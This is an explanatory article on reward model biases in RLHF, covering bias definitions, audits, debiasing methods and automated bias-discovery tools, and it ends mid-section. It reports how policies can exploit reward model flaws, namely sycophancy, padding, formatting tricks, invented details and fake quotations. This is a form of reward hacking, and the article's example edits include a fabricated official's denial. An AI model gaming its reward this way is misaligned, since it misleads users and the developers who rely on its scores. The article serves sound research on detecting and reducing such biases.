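# Automated discovery of unanticipated reward model biases and their use as fresh test sets

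## What a reward model bias is and why a fixed list makes a weak test

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number meant to represent how good the response is. Developers of large language models use reward models in the later stages of training, when they want a model to be helpful, accurate or polite but have no formula for these qualities. Instead, they collect comparisons in which people or other models look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model learns to predict these choices and can then score far more text than any group of people could read.

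A reward model learns from annotators' choices between responses, and it also picks up features that merely coincided with those choices. If annotators mostly chose longer answers, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and a language model trained on its scores becomes long-winded. This kind of systematic error is called a reward model bias. Researchers found the familiar biases, such as those toward length, heavy formatting and flattery, by suspecting them and then measuring them. Newer tools search automatically for biases that nobody has suspected. The biases they find might also make good tests of methods meant to reduce bias, since the designers of a method could not have prepared for them.

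### Training a reward model, and training against it

The usual procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each training item consists of a prompt $x$, the response $y_w$ that the annotator preferred and the response $y_l$ that lost. Developers fit the reward model $R$ by minimising the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

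The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons, and turns a gap in reward into a probability. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, the gap represents the log odds that a human labeller will prefer one response to the other. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, a gap of 1 predicts a 73% preference and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Only differences count, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself. The loss also doesn't distinguish between good and accidental reasons for a preference.

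Developers most often use the scores to train a second model, the policy, with an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, give the quantity to maximise as $R(x,y)-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. A simpler method, best-of-N sampling, requires no further training. The language model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Both methods favour high-scoring responses, and some ways of raising the score are easier than others. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, point out that a policy can change its formatting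 much more easily than it can improve its content.

### Attributes, counterfactual pairs and bias strength

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) give definitions precise enough to compute. An attribute is a textual feature described in words, such as "opens by complimenting the question", together with a yes-or-no test $A$ for whether a text has it.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain in *RATE* why comparing the average scores of responses with and without an attribute isn't a reliable way to tell whether a reward model favors it. If the negative-sounding responses in a collection also contain more typos, the comparison can show a large effect of sentiment even if the reward model only penalizes typos.

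A counterfactual pair avoids the confusion. It consists of two versions of one response that differ only in whether they have the attribute, and a language model acting as the rewriter makes the edits. The bias strength of $R$ towards $A$ is the average change in reward,

$$R(A)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{i}\big[R(x,y^{i}_{A=1})-R(x,y^{i}_{A=0})\big],$$

over the prompts $x$ in a fixed collection (the audit distribution) and the pairs $i$ for each prompt. A reference judge, which may be a person or a strong language model, compares the same pairs. A pair counts 1 if the judge prefers the version with the attribute, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise, and the average is $J(A)$. Wang and colleagues call $A$ a bias when $R(A)>0$ and $J(A)<0.5$.

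Take the compliment attribute and five responses. The rewriter adds a compliment to each, and the reward changes by +0.8, +0.5, −0.1, +0.6 and +0.2. The changes sum to 2.0, so the bias strength is +0.4. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of that size predicts that annotators would pick the flattering version about 60% of the time. The reference judge prefers it in one pair of the five, so $J(A)=0.2$, and the attribute counts as a bias. (Nobody should believe it on five pairs, though. A judge that tossed a fair coin would side with the compliment once or never in almost a fifth of such trials.)

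All of this depends on edits that change only the intended attribute, which language models seldom manage perfectly. A rewriter told to change only a response's sentiment tends to fix its typos too. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite the response, then rewrite the result, and compare the two rewrites, so that both sides have had their typos fixed. Their proof that the stray changes cancel assumes that these changes don't depend on the direction of the edit, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the attribute's own. As precautions, Wang and colleagues ask for minimal edits and use rewriters from three companies, whose stray changes should be less alike.

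The judge's threshold also affects what counts as a bias. The formal definition excludes attributes the judge is indifferent to, though rewarding something worthless is surely also an error. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter standard that doesn't involve a judge. They hold that an unbiased reward model should split evenly between two responses that differ only in format, whichever format people prefer. A preference for lists can therefore be a bias by their standard but an accurate prediction of human taste by the judge-based one.

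### Biases that people found by suspecting them

Several groups had noticed that responses grew longer after RLHF and mostly attributed this to PPO. Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or a piece of one) and measured how much the reward improved within each bin, where length could explain little of the gain. These within-bin gains made up 2% of the total improvement on WebGPT, a set of human-labelled answers to open questions, and 27% and 53% on two other datasets. The team then replaced the learned reward with a score based only on closeness to a longer target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat its starting point in 56% of simulated comparisons, compared with 58% for a policy trained with the real reward model. After trying changes at each stage of the pipeline, they traced most of the problem to the reward models.

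Zhang and colleagues chose seven formatting patterns to check: length, bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone. They took responses that had a pattern, removed it, and compared the scores across 200 pairs. FsfairX, a widely used reward model, preferred the bold version in 95.5% of them. They also showed that a small amount of training data can create such a preference. When added pairs in which the list version always won made up 0.7% of the training data, a reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%.

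Reward models can also favor sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users or flattering them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tested the preference model (another name for a reward model) behind Anthropic's Claude 2. Best-of-N selection with this model gave consistently more sycophantic responses than selection with a comparison model designed to be non-sycophantic. The usual explanation is that annotators like agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) qualifies this explanation. In three preference datasets, it found that the preferred responses were only somewhat more validating, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Because agreeing with the user is a bias on some prompts and a merit on others, it is hard to audit with a single average.

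Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, searched more broadly. They ran six language models as judges on existing benchmarks, read the errors, guessed at patterns and tested each guess on further examples. After discarding the guesses that failed, they had six types of bias. One is "concreteness", which means giving extra credit for specific-looking figures and citations. Another is a preference for responses that make up content when the user forgot to attach the text. This method can discover new biases, but only as fast as people can read the errors, and someone has to notice a pattern before anyone can test it.

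### A current audit by hand

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) updated the list by auditing five open reward models: three from Skywork's second-generation family, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older one from OpenAssistant built on the DeBERTa language model. Skywork-Llama-8B had the top score on RewardBench 2, a standard accuracy benchmark, at the time.

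For length, they used school mathematics problems and compared a wrong answer with a correct one that was either concise (about 170 words) or padded (about 480). For overconfidence, they put a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer. For sycophancy, they kept only the questions that a reward model got right unaided, then had the user suggest a wrong answer.

| Reward model | Prefers the correct answer when concise | Prefers the correct answer when padded | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | Sides with the user's wrong answer |
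|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |

All three known biases persist, but the effect of length differs between models. DeBERTa performs at chance until padding makes the correct answer the longer one, whereas the four newer models lose between 7.5 and 25 points when the correct answer is wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues interpret the result as overcorrection. All four models would have passed a test that checked only for a preference for long responses. These results are for mathematics. On RewardBench 2's mixed prompts, the same four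 models' rewards still rise with length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, perhaps because longer responses there are often better.

The audit also found two biases that nobody had described in reward models. One concerns the order of options in multiple-choice questions. DeBERTa does better when the correct option comes last, while the other four models tend to do better when it comes first. The size of the effect varies. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the gap is 24 points on the mathematics questions and zero on BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. The idea came by analogy with language models, which were already well known to show position effects when answering multiple-choice questions.

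The other new bias is a preference for particular models' styles. For each of ten language models, Fein and colleagues computed how probable a response is under that model compared with the other nine, and correlated this with the reward over 4,800 responses. The correlations average about 0.1 in absolute value and reach 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. This evidence is weaker than the rest of the audit because it involves no edited pairs and no judge. If responses in one model's style are also better, the correlation partly reflects their quality.

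### Debiasing, and what a held-out test holds out

A debiasing method changes a reward model's data, training or scoring so that its scores depend less on biases. *BiasReducer* (2026) divides existing methods into those that alter training and those that edit a finished model, and notes that the editing methods usually need someone to specify the bias in advance. Fein and colleagues use an editing method. They gather examples with and without the bias, take the difference between the two groups' average internal activations as a direction $\mathbf{p}$, and replace each activation $\mathbf{h}$ with $\mathbf{h}-\alpha(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$, which removes some or all of its component along $\mathbf{p}$. On padded correct answers, this raises AllenAI-Llama-8B from 56.2% to 75.5%. It fails on sycophancy because it cannot reduce agreement with users who are wrong without also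 reducing agreement with users who are right or making something else worse. An audit cannot show how well the correction works once a policy trains against it, which requires training runs.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, change the training data instead. They name five biases (length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), have a language model write biased versions of rejected responses, and train the reward model to score these below the preferred response. They test it on counterfactual pairs for the same five features, and its average disagreement with the human majority vote falls from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement drops by 22.8 points for vagueness but only 3.4 for length. It rises for structure (12.6% to 17.3%) and sycophancy (40.6% to 44.4%), which the researchers again attribute to overcorrection.

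The test pairs in that study are new to the reward model, but the five named biases are not, which weakens the test. Known biases can enter through the data, as they do here, or through the method. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) builds its correction around five style biases, chosen because earlier work or the researchers' own experiments had already shown them. Known biases can also enter through tuning. When Fein and colleagues tried to make expressed confidence track correctness, full strength ($\alpha=1$) roughly doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for Skywork-Llama-8B, where half strength was harmless. Anyone who sets $\alpha$ using such scores has fitted the method to that bias, even if no training example mentions it.

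An ordinary held-out test, which sets aside examples of known biases, can show whether a correction for flattery also works on new flattering responses, but not whether it helps with a bias that nobody listed. Researchers tend to test a few named biases to stand for the rest. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) checks its method on length and sycophancy as "representative" spurious attributes. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) covers four named biases, and its sycophancy test counts how often the phrase "Yes, you are right." appears in a policy's responses, so it would miss flattery worded any other way.

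Park and colleagues built a debiasing dataset of 8,504 items alongside their six bias types and used it to derive a new reward model from FsfairX. Zhang and colleagues then tested both models on their formatting pairs, which the six types do not cover. The preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, so the debiasing had some benefit outside the six types, but the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. With 200 pairs per pattern, a rise of that size is unlikely to be noise. Debiasing may not be the only cause, because Park and colleagues made the new model by merging FsfairX with a second, retrained model, and the merging may have contributed. It is also unclear whether the rise is a fault, because in Bharadwaj and colleagues' data, structure is the feature on which reward models agree with people most. Still, a test built on the original six types could not have revealed the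 change. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gives a reason to expect more such cases: correcting one bias can push optimisation towards another.

One remedy is a fresh test set, made of test pairs built from biases that played no part in the debiasing method's design or data. Zhang and colleagues' list was close to a fresh test set for Park and colleagues' model, largely by luck. Producing such tests on purpose requires a discovery tool, which is an automated procedure that searches a reward model for biases without a fixed list, and a reference judge, which decides which of the tool's finds are errors and which are good taste. The value of the result depends on how independent the debiasing method, the discovery tool and the reference judge are. Language models can write the debiasing data, propose the candidate biases and judge them. If similar models do all three jobs, a bias they all miss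 will be absent from both the training data and the test, and a reward model with this shared blind spot will appear unbiased on the test.

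## Experiments in which a language model proposes biases and rewrites test them

Wang and colleagues built a discovery tool that uses language models to automate most of what Park and colleagues did by hand. One model proposes attributes, other models edit responses to add them, and the target reward model scores both versions. The target was Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model from the same family as three of the five that Fein and colleagues audited. This kind of experiment can show that an attribute causes the reward to rise, provided the edit changed nothing else that the reward model responds to.

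### From sampled responses to a short list

Wang and colleagues wrote 20 one-line topics by hand, ranging from Python debugging to requests for confirmation of a conspiracy theory, and generated synthetic user prompts for each. This let them control what they tested but made the prompts somewhat less realistic. A few prompts are off topic. For example, one generated for "assistance with common unethical behavior" asks whether public libraries offer free film streaming. Six language models, with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers.

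The proposer is a language model. The researchers show it several responses to one prompt, sorted by score, without telling it that it is looking for biases. They also reverse the scores, so that the responses with the highest rewards appear to be the worst, and ask which simple, general features are more common among the low scorers. A language model trying to explain low scores will look for faults, and because the scores are reversed, any fault it names is one the reward model may be rewarding.

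The tool merges similar proposals into 64 attributes per topic, and a rewriter adds each attribute to responses to 16 prompts. The tool first measures the change in reward, then runs the reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, only on the attributes that pass, because the judge accounts for most of the cost. The early filters are lenient, removing at most 40% of attributes for failing to raise the reward and at most 30% because the judge favors them.

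From the remaining attributes, the tool selects those with a high bias strength $R(A)$ and a low judge win rate $J(A)$. An attribute is on the Pareto frontier if no other attribute beats it on both measures. Suppose three attributes raise the reward by 2.0, 1.0 and 0.8 and have win rates of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. The first two are on the frontier because the first has the largest effect on the reward and the second has the lowest win rate. The third is not, because the second beats it on both measures. The tool takes the attributes on the frontier, then those on the frontier of the rest, and repeats this until it has 16. This selection keeps both mild faults that raise the reward a lot and serious faults that raise it a little.

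In each of four more rounds, a language model writes four variations on every surviving attribute after seeing that attribute's history and the rest of the population. The search then selects from the existing attributes and their variations together, using 32 newly sampled prompts, and keeps ten attributes after the last round. It tests 320 attributes per topic in total, 64 at the start and 64 in each later round.

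### Checking the finalists

Some finalists will have survived partly by luck, so their measured strength will tend to fall on new data. Wang and colleagues therefore validated the finalists with three rewriters (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast), inspected the survivors by hand, and measured them again on a test set of unseen prompts. This test set had roughly 250 edited pairs for each attribute and rewriter.

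Each rewriter's pairs give a p-value, the probability of an effect at least as large as the one observed if the attribute made no difference. The researchers required an effect to appear with at least two of the three rewriters, in case one had made a mistake. They tested this by doubling the middle of the three p-values. One faulty rewriter can make only one p-value misleadingly small, so the middle one stays large unless a second rewriter's pairs also show the effect.

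They then applied a Bonferroni correction, which adjusts for the number of attributes tested. With a threshold of 0.01, independent tests of 17 worthless attributes would have about a 16% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Multiplying every p-value by 17 before comparing it with 0.01 lowers this chance to 1% or less. If the three rewriters gave p-values of 0.00001, 0.0002 and 0.3, the doubled middle value would be 0.0004 and the corrected value would be 0.0068, so the attribute would pass.

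Wang and colleagues describe the correction in one place as applying within each topic, which would multiply each p-value by only two or three, and in another as applying to all 17 candidates. Their published p-values follow the stricter version. Under the looser one, two more attributes would be significant for the reward model but not for the judge, so the number significant for both would not change. Neither version corrects for the thousands of attributes that the search tried and dropped, but this isn't necessary because the test prompts were not used in the search.

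However, the researchers applied the two-of-three rule separately to the reward and to the judge, so different pairs of rewriters can support the two findings. This happened with two attributes, as the results below show.

### What the search found

Seventeen candidate biases from seven topics reached the test set, and ten of them were significant for both the reward model and the judge. The table lists these ten, with results for GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku and Grok in that order.

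| Attribute added | Topic | Change in reward | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes a named official or agency, with no citation | Made-up events | +1.29, +1.24, +1.10 | 0.18, 0.14, 0.08 |
| Explains technical terms in brief parentheses | The model's consciousness | +2.16, +1.47, +1.54 | 0.36, 0.39, 0.26 |
| Claims to "continuously learn" | The model's consciousness | +0.84, +0.95, +0.57 | 0.12, 0.11, 0.12 |
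| Opens by claiming to be objective and unbiased | Political opinions | +1.16, +1.33, +1.32 | 0.36, 0.41, 0.40 |
| Puts triple spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.27, +1.20, +1.00 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 |
| Praises vigilance as responsible scepticism | Conspiracy theories | +0.24, +1.05, +0.39 | 0.22, 0.36, 0.09 |
| Suggests a mental health professional in case of distress | Conspiracy theories | +2.80, +3.20, +2.46 | 0.21, 0.26, 0.17 |
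| Encourages the user to gather evidence | Conspiracy theories | +1.73, +2.08, −0.17 | 0.32, 0.55, 0.11 |
| Adds a checklist for reporting the behaviour | Unethical requests | +2.07, +1.77, +0.58 | 0.12, 0.33, 0.16 |
| Describes mistakes that lead to getting caught | Unethical requests | +1.87, +1.57, +0.12 | 0.23, 0.57, 0.21 |

These effects are large. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gain of 1.2 predicts that annotators would choose the edited version 77% of the time, and a gain of 2.8 predicts 94%. For eight of the ten, edits from at least two rewriters raise the reward while the judge prefers the original. The exceptions are the advice to gather evidence and the description of mistakes that lead to getting caught. For these two, Claude Haiku's edits raise the reward, but the judge slightly prefers them to the originals. Grok's edits barely change the reward, though the judge prefers the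 originals. Only GPT-5 mini's edits raise the reward and make the response worse in the judge's view, so these two results depend on how one model carried out the instruction.

Among the other seven candidates, ending a Python answer with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9 with every rewriter, one of the most consistent effects in the study. The judge was exactly indifferent to the phrase, so it does not meet the formal definition of a bias. Another candidate was long, multi-sentence bullets in ideas for TikTok videos. GPT-5 mini's edits raised the reward by 6.37, far more than for any other candidate, while Claude Haiku's raised it by 0.27 and Grok's by 0.99. An audit that used only GPT-5 mini would have reported this as the strongest bias.

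Using several rewriters was therefore useful, but there was only one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It comes from the same company as Claude Haiku, and for 11 of the 17 candidates it preferred the edited version most often when Haiku had made the edit. Haiku may edit more gracefully, or the judge may favour text from its own model family. A second judge from another company would help distinguish these explanations.

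Wang and colleagues report findings only for Skywork's second-generation family, citing cost. Their ICML 2026 abstract matches the preprint's, and the lay summary still refers to a single strong open reward model. It is therefore unknown whether other companies' reward models share these ten biases. The same attributes would be easy to test on another reward model, since researchers would only need to score the same edited pairs with it.

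### Triple spaces

Triple spacing is the least expected of the ten. It doesn't help readers, and the judge preferred the spaced version in only 2% of pairs. None of the sampled responses that the researchers checked contained triple spaces, so the proposer is unlikely to have picked up the pattern from its examples. The tool reached it over four generations, in which a model varied an earlier attribute and selection kept the variations that scored well. This is the best single example in favor of iterating, because a proposer that only describes its samples can't easily suggest something absent from them. People listing possible biases would probably have missed it too.

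Wang and colleagues measure bias by editing responses. They considered defining it by comparing naturally occurring responses with and without an attribute, but rejected that definition because some attributes are too rare to sample, with triple spacing an extreme case.

The researchers then tested the same attribute on all 20 topics, with very uneven results:

| Topic | Change in reward from triple spacing |
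|---|---|
| Confirming a conspiracy theory | +2.37 ± 0.24 |
| The model's consciousness | +2.31 ± 0.22 |
| Political opinions | +1.39 ± 0.31 |
| Medical advice | +1.09 ± 0.31 |
| How-to guides for everyday tasks | +0.25 ± 0.31 |
| School mathematics | −1.42 ± 0.24 |
| Python debugging | −2.20 ± 0.25 |
| Short scientific explanations | −2.34 ± 0.37 |
| Workplace emails | −3.68 ± 0.43 |

The effect is clearly positive in 11 topics, clearly negative in seven and too small to call in two. The average over all 20 is about +0.07. An audit that pooled the topics would therefore find almost no effect, even though triple spacing raises the reward strongly in some conversations and lowers it even more strongly in others. A test set built from this finding has to specify the topic. A debiasing method could also move the pooled average closer to zero without reducing the bias in any topic.

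If an attribute's effect can change sign between political opinions and workplace emails, as the table suggests, then the mix of topics largely determines which biases a search can find. Wang and colleagues wrote the topics themselves, and they acknowledge that the resulting prompts may not match what real users ask.

### Invented details, and descriptions that are too narrow

The uncited quotation came from prompts about events that sound plausible but never happened. In one, the user asks whether a newspaper called the *Continental Times* had published a correction to a poll. In the original response, the assistant says it can't provide information about specific articles. The rewriter added a sentence in which an editor-in-chief named Jane Doe denies the claim. Edits like this raised the reward by 1.1 to 1.3 on average.

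To test whether the preference for fake quotations was part of a general preference for made-up content, Wang and colleagues wrote a broader attribute about invented details before looking at the test results. They also told the rewriters not to change whether the response refused or complied. On the test set, the broader attribute raised the reward by 2.52 ± 0.51, about twice as much as the quotations had, and the judge preferred the edited version in only 15.6% of pairs. The reward model clearly favors invented details even without quotations, though some of the increase may come from larger edits, since a response has room for many invented details but perhaps only one quotation.

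The search is prone to such narrow descriptions because the proposer works from a handful of responses and names something that distinguishes the high-reward ones. Many descriptions fit the same handful, and selection favours the one that produces the largest reward and the strongest dislike, whether or not it is the most general. Wang and colleagues point out that a description may also name a feature that merely accompanies the real cause. They don't count these as false positives, since adding the described attribute does raise the reward, but they recommend reading the attributes and the edited pairs by hand.

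A narrow description of a bias causes practical problems for a fresh test set. Suppose a developer trains a reward model to stop rewarding uncited quotations and then tests it only on uncited quotations. The model would pass even if it still rewarded invented dates and statistics. A debiasing method designed to reduce fabrication in general may also have covered uncited quotations already, in which case they are not a fresh test, even if they were labeled a new bias in the search.

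### Whether iteration helps

Wang and colleagues compared three versions of the search, each of which proposed 320 attributes per topic. The deepest, described above, used five rounds with four variations per survivor. A second used three rounds with eight variations per survivor. The flat version used a single round, in which a language model wrote four variations on each of 64 starting attributes before any were scored, and all 320 were then tested together.

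Counting the biases that each version finds would be misleading, since a search could find one bias and describe it ten times. The researchers devised a diversity-adjusted bias strength for this purpose. They discard attributes whose judge win rate exceeds a chosen threshold and sort the rest by bias strength. An embedding model turns each description into a vector $e_i$ of length 1, so that descriptions with similar meanings point in similar directions. The score is

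$$\mathrm{DABS}=\sum_i R(A_i)\,\Big(1-\max_{j<i}\langle e_i,e_j\rangle\Big),$$

where the inner product $\langle e_i,e_j\rangle$ is close to 1 for two descriptions that mean nearly the same thing. The strongest attribute counts in full, and each later one counts less the more it resembles an attribute above it. Take three attributes with strengths 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0. If the second has a similarity of 0.9 to the first, it adds only 0.15. If the third's closest match has a similarity of 0.3, it adds 0.70, and the total is 2.85. The score is only as good as the embedding model's idea of similarity, and it has no way to detect that two differently worded attributes have the same underlying cause.

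The five-round search did best, followed by the three-round search and then the flat one. This order was roughly consistent across the six topics in which anything passed validation. But the researchers ran each version only once because of cost, and chance affects every stage of the search, through the responses the models produce, the attributes the proposer suggests, and the prompts the tool draws. A single run can't show how much a version's score would vary between runs.

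There is weak evidence that the search's results would vary a good deal between runs. The main results came from the same settings as the five-round search in this comparison, and they included three attributes from the political topic, including triple spacing. The six topics in the comparison do not include the political one. If these were separate runs, repeating the search with identical settings did not reproduce one of its most striking finds.

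The comparison also mixes two possible benefits of depth: better ideas and repeated testing. An attribute that survives several rounds is measured on a new batch of prompts each time, so candidates that scored well by luck tend to drop out. The flat search chooses its ten finalists from 320 attributes after measuring each one once, so more of the lucky ones remain and fail at validation. Some of the deep search's advantage may therefore come from repeated testing rather than better ideas. Measuring the flat search's leading candidates for a few extra rounds, without any mutation, would separate the two. The evidence supports the milder wording in the abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, where Wang and colleagues claim only that iteration "provides benefits" over flat search. The preprint and the ICML version use "outperforms".

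### Edits that change more than the attribute

Wang and colleagues told the rewriter to make minimal edits and leave existing mistakes uncorrected. To check the results, GPT-5 mini graded a sample of edits for minimality and gave at least 95% of each rewriter's edits a 9 or 10 out of 10. GPT-5 mini was also one of the three rewriters, so some of the edits it graded were its own. In another check, a language model compared an original with its edited version and guessed which attribute the rewriter had added. A second model rated 93% of the guesses as essentially correct.

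These checks would catch a careless rewrite, but a small stray change could pass both and still affect the reward. When two rewriters add the same attribute to the same response, the changes in reward have a correlation of only about 0.5, so much of the effect on any single pair depends on how the rewriter added the attribute. Averaging over many pairs removes this noise only if the stray changes do not consistently raise or lower the reward.

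In the randomly chosen examples that the researchers published for the quotation, mental-health and getting-caught attributes, eight of the nine original responses are refusals or one-line statements that the model can't help. For example, one user asks how to dodge a speeding ticket, and the original response is "I can't help with this." The edited version adds a list of the mistakes that get drivers caught and grows from 5 words to 29, even though the rewriter's instructions include preserving the approximate length. The reward model may favor information about getting caught, or it may favor almost anything over a bare refusal. In either case it is probably making an error, since the judge disfavored the additions, but the attribute's name may not describe that error correctly.

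### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues developed RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) to deal with stray changes. Its basic idea, comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, is easiest to follow in symbols. Suppose a response $y$ lacks the attribute. Write $y'$ for the version in which the rewriter has added it, and $y''$ for the version in which the rewriter has taken it out again. Let $g(1)$ and $g(0)$ be the parts of the reward that depend on whether the attribute is present, together with whatever the rewriter never touches. Let $h$ be the part that depends on features the rewriter may disturb, such as typos. A single rewrite measures

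$$R(x,y')-R(x,y)=\underbrace{g(1)-g(0)}_{\text{attribute}}+\underbrace{h(y')-h(y)}_{\text{rewriter}}.$$

The second term is the problem, because it gives the attribute credit for corrected spelling. RATE measures this instead:

$$R(x,y')-R(x,y'')=g(1)-g(0)+\big[h(y')-h(y'')\big].$$

Both versions have now been through the rewriter. If the rewriter disturbs the response in the same way when it adds the attribute as when it removes it, $h(y')$ and $h(y'')$ are equal on average and the bracketed term is zero. For a response that already has the attribute, the rewriter removes the attribute and then puts it back, and the comparison is again between the two rewrites.

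Reber and colleagues tested RATE on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its reward. They added typos to the reviews that did. One such review opened "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", and the reward model FsfairX gave it −7.6. GPT-4o, asked to make it start with a consonant, wrote "Great to see some of my favorite stars" and also corrected the spelling, which raised the reward to −5.6. Asked to make this version start with a vowel again, it wrote "It was great to see", which also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2.0, while comparing the two rewrites, as RATE does, gives an effect of zero. Across the whole set, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, and RATE's stayed close to zero.

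The correction can also remove the effect of changes in substance. In a dialogue dataset, one original response asked the user to clarify what "task rabbit" meant. GPT-4o, asked only to make the tone positive, explained what the company does. The reward from another model, ArmoRM, rose from 0.077 to 0.108. When GPT-4o then made the tone negative, it kept the explanation, and the reward fell to 0.094. The estimated effect of a positive tone is 0.031 with the single rewrite and 0.014 with the double rewrite, so more than half of the apparent effect in this example came from the added explanation.

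RATE's double rewrite changed some conclusions about real reward models. Reber and colleagues estimated the effect of length both with RATE and by comparing the average rewards of existing long and short responses. The plain comparison gave much larger effects, and they suggest that what people call length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. They also examined the model that Park and colleagues had derived from FsfairX to reduce several biases, including length bias. RATE showed less improvement on length than the plain comparison did, so the plain comparison may have made the debiasing look more successful than it was. RATE also suggested that the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

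To save money, Wang and colleagues rewrite each response only once and use the unedited response as the version without the attribute, reasoning that most sampled responses lack it. But some attributes are more common. A third of the responses about conspiracy theories, for example, already praised the user's vigilance. Wang and colleagues' agreement rule and RATE's double rewrite guard against different errors. Requiring two rewriters to agree removes the quirks of any one model, but not a habit that all three share, such as tidying up awkward sentences. Rewriting twice would remove a shared habit, and the extra edit per response costs little. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 for both rewrites of 25,000 film reviews.

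However, the double rewrite would not settle the question about refusals, because it cancels only the changes that the rewriter makes in both directions. Adding advice to a five-word refusal makes it longer, and removing the advice makes it short again, so the difference in length remains in the comparison. RATE's proof assumes that this situation does not occur. Settling the question would require a different control, such as adding a neutral sentence of the same length as the advice to the same refusals and subtracting the resulting change in reward.

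## Experiments that infer biases from a model's mistakes and rankings

Wang and colleagues' search samples new responses for every topic. Another approach, which Park and colleagues carried out by hand, is to examine how a model ranked pairs of existing answers. Two systems now automate this. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) studies judge models, which are language models that compare two answers, write out their reasoning and pick a winner. Some developers use judge models to supply the reward in training, so a judge model's biases can affect a policy in the same way as a reward model's. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary reward models, which return only a score.

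### Asking a judge to explain its errors

BiasScope works on items, each with a question, a good answer and a bad one. It keeps a library of biases that starts with seven known ones: length, position, appeals to authority, mentions of well-known models, inattention to faulty reasoning, emotional tone, and claims that a text is an improved draft. Each round has five steps.

1. For each item, a teacher model (Qwen2.5-72B) draws a bias from the library at random and rewrites the bad answer to exploit it.
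2. The judge model compares the two answers. The system collects the items where it prefers the bad one, along with its reasoning.
3. The judge model gets its own reasoning back and has to explain in more detail why its choice was better. Lai and colleagues expect this to bring out more of the faulty thinking.
4. The teacher reads the explanation, decides whether a cognitive bias caused the error and, if so, names and defines it. It drops any bias that repeats one already in the library.
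5. The teacher rewrites every bad answer in a separate test set to exploit the new candidate. If the judge model's error rate is higher than on the original answers, the candidate joins the library.

The first four steps use RewardBench, which has 2,985 items. The fifth uses JudgeBench, which has 620 pairs of answers on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. In each pair, one answer is objectively correct and the other is subtly wrong, so BiasScope doesn't need a reference judge to determine which is better.

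Lai and colleagues ran up to four rounds on each of seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The number of validated biases ranged from 14 for Qwen3-8B to 48 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. On average, the models' error rate on JudgeBench was 6.9 points higher with the rewritten answers. The increase was smallest for Qwen2.5-1.5B (4.5 points) and largest for LLaMA-3.1-8B (10.8 points).

The number of biases found depends heavily on the set-up. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the usual teacher found 29 biases, while GPT-OSS-120B found 19 and GPT-OSS-20B found 9 when used as teachers instead. For Mistral-7B, a single round on a quarter of another dataset gave 12 biases, and a round on all of it gave 27. The extra explanation in step 3 made less difference, raising the count from 25 to 27 for one model and from 43 to 48 for another.

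### What a rise in errors shows

Lai and colleagues take their criterion from *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which measured 12 named biases in judge models. A judge model counts as having a bias if it picks a bad answer rewritten to exploit that bias. BiasScope accepts a candidate bias after any rise in the error rate, even the 0.16 percentage points that one extra error adds on 620 pairs.

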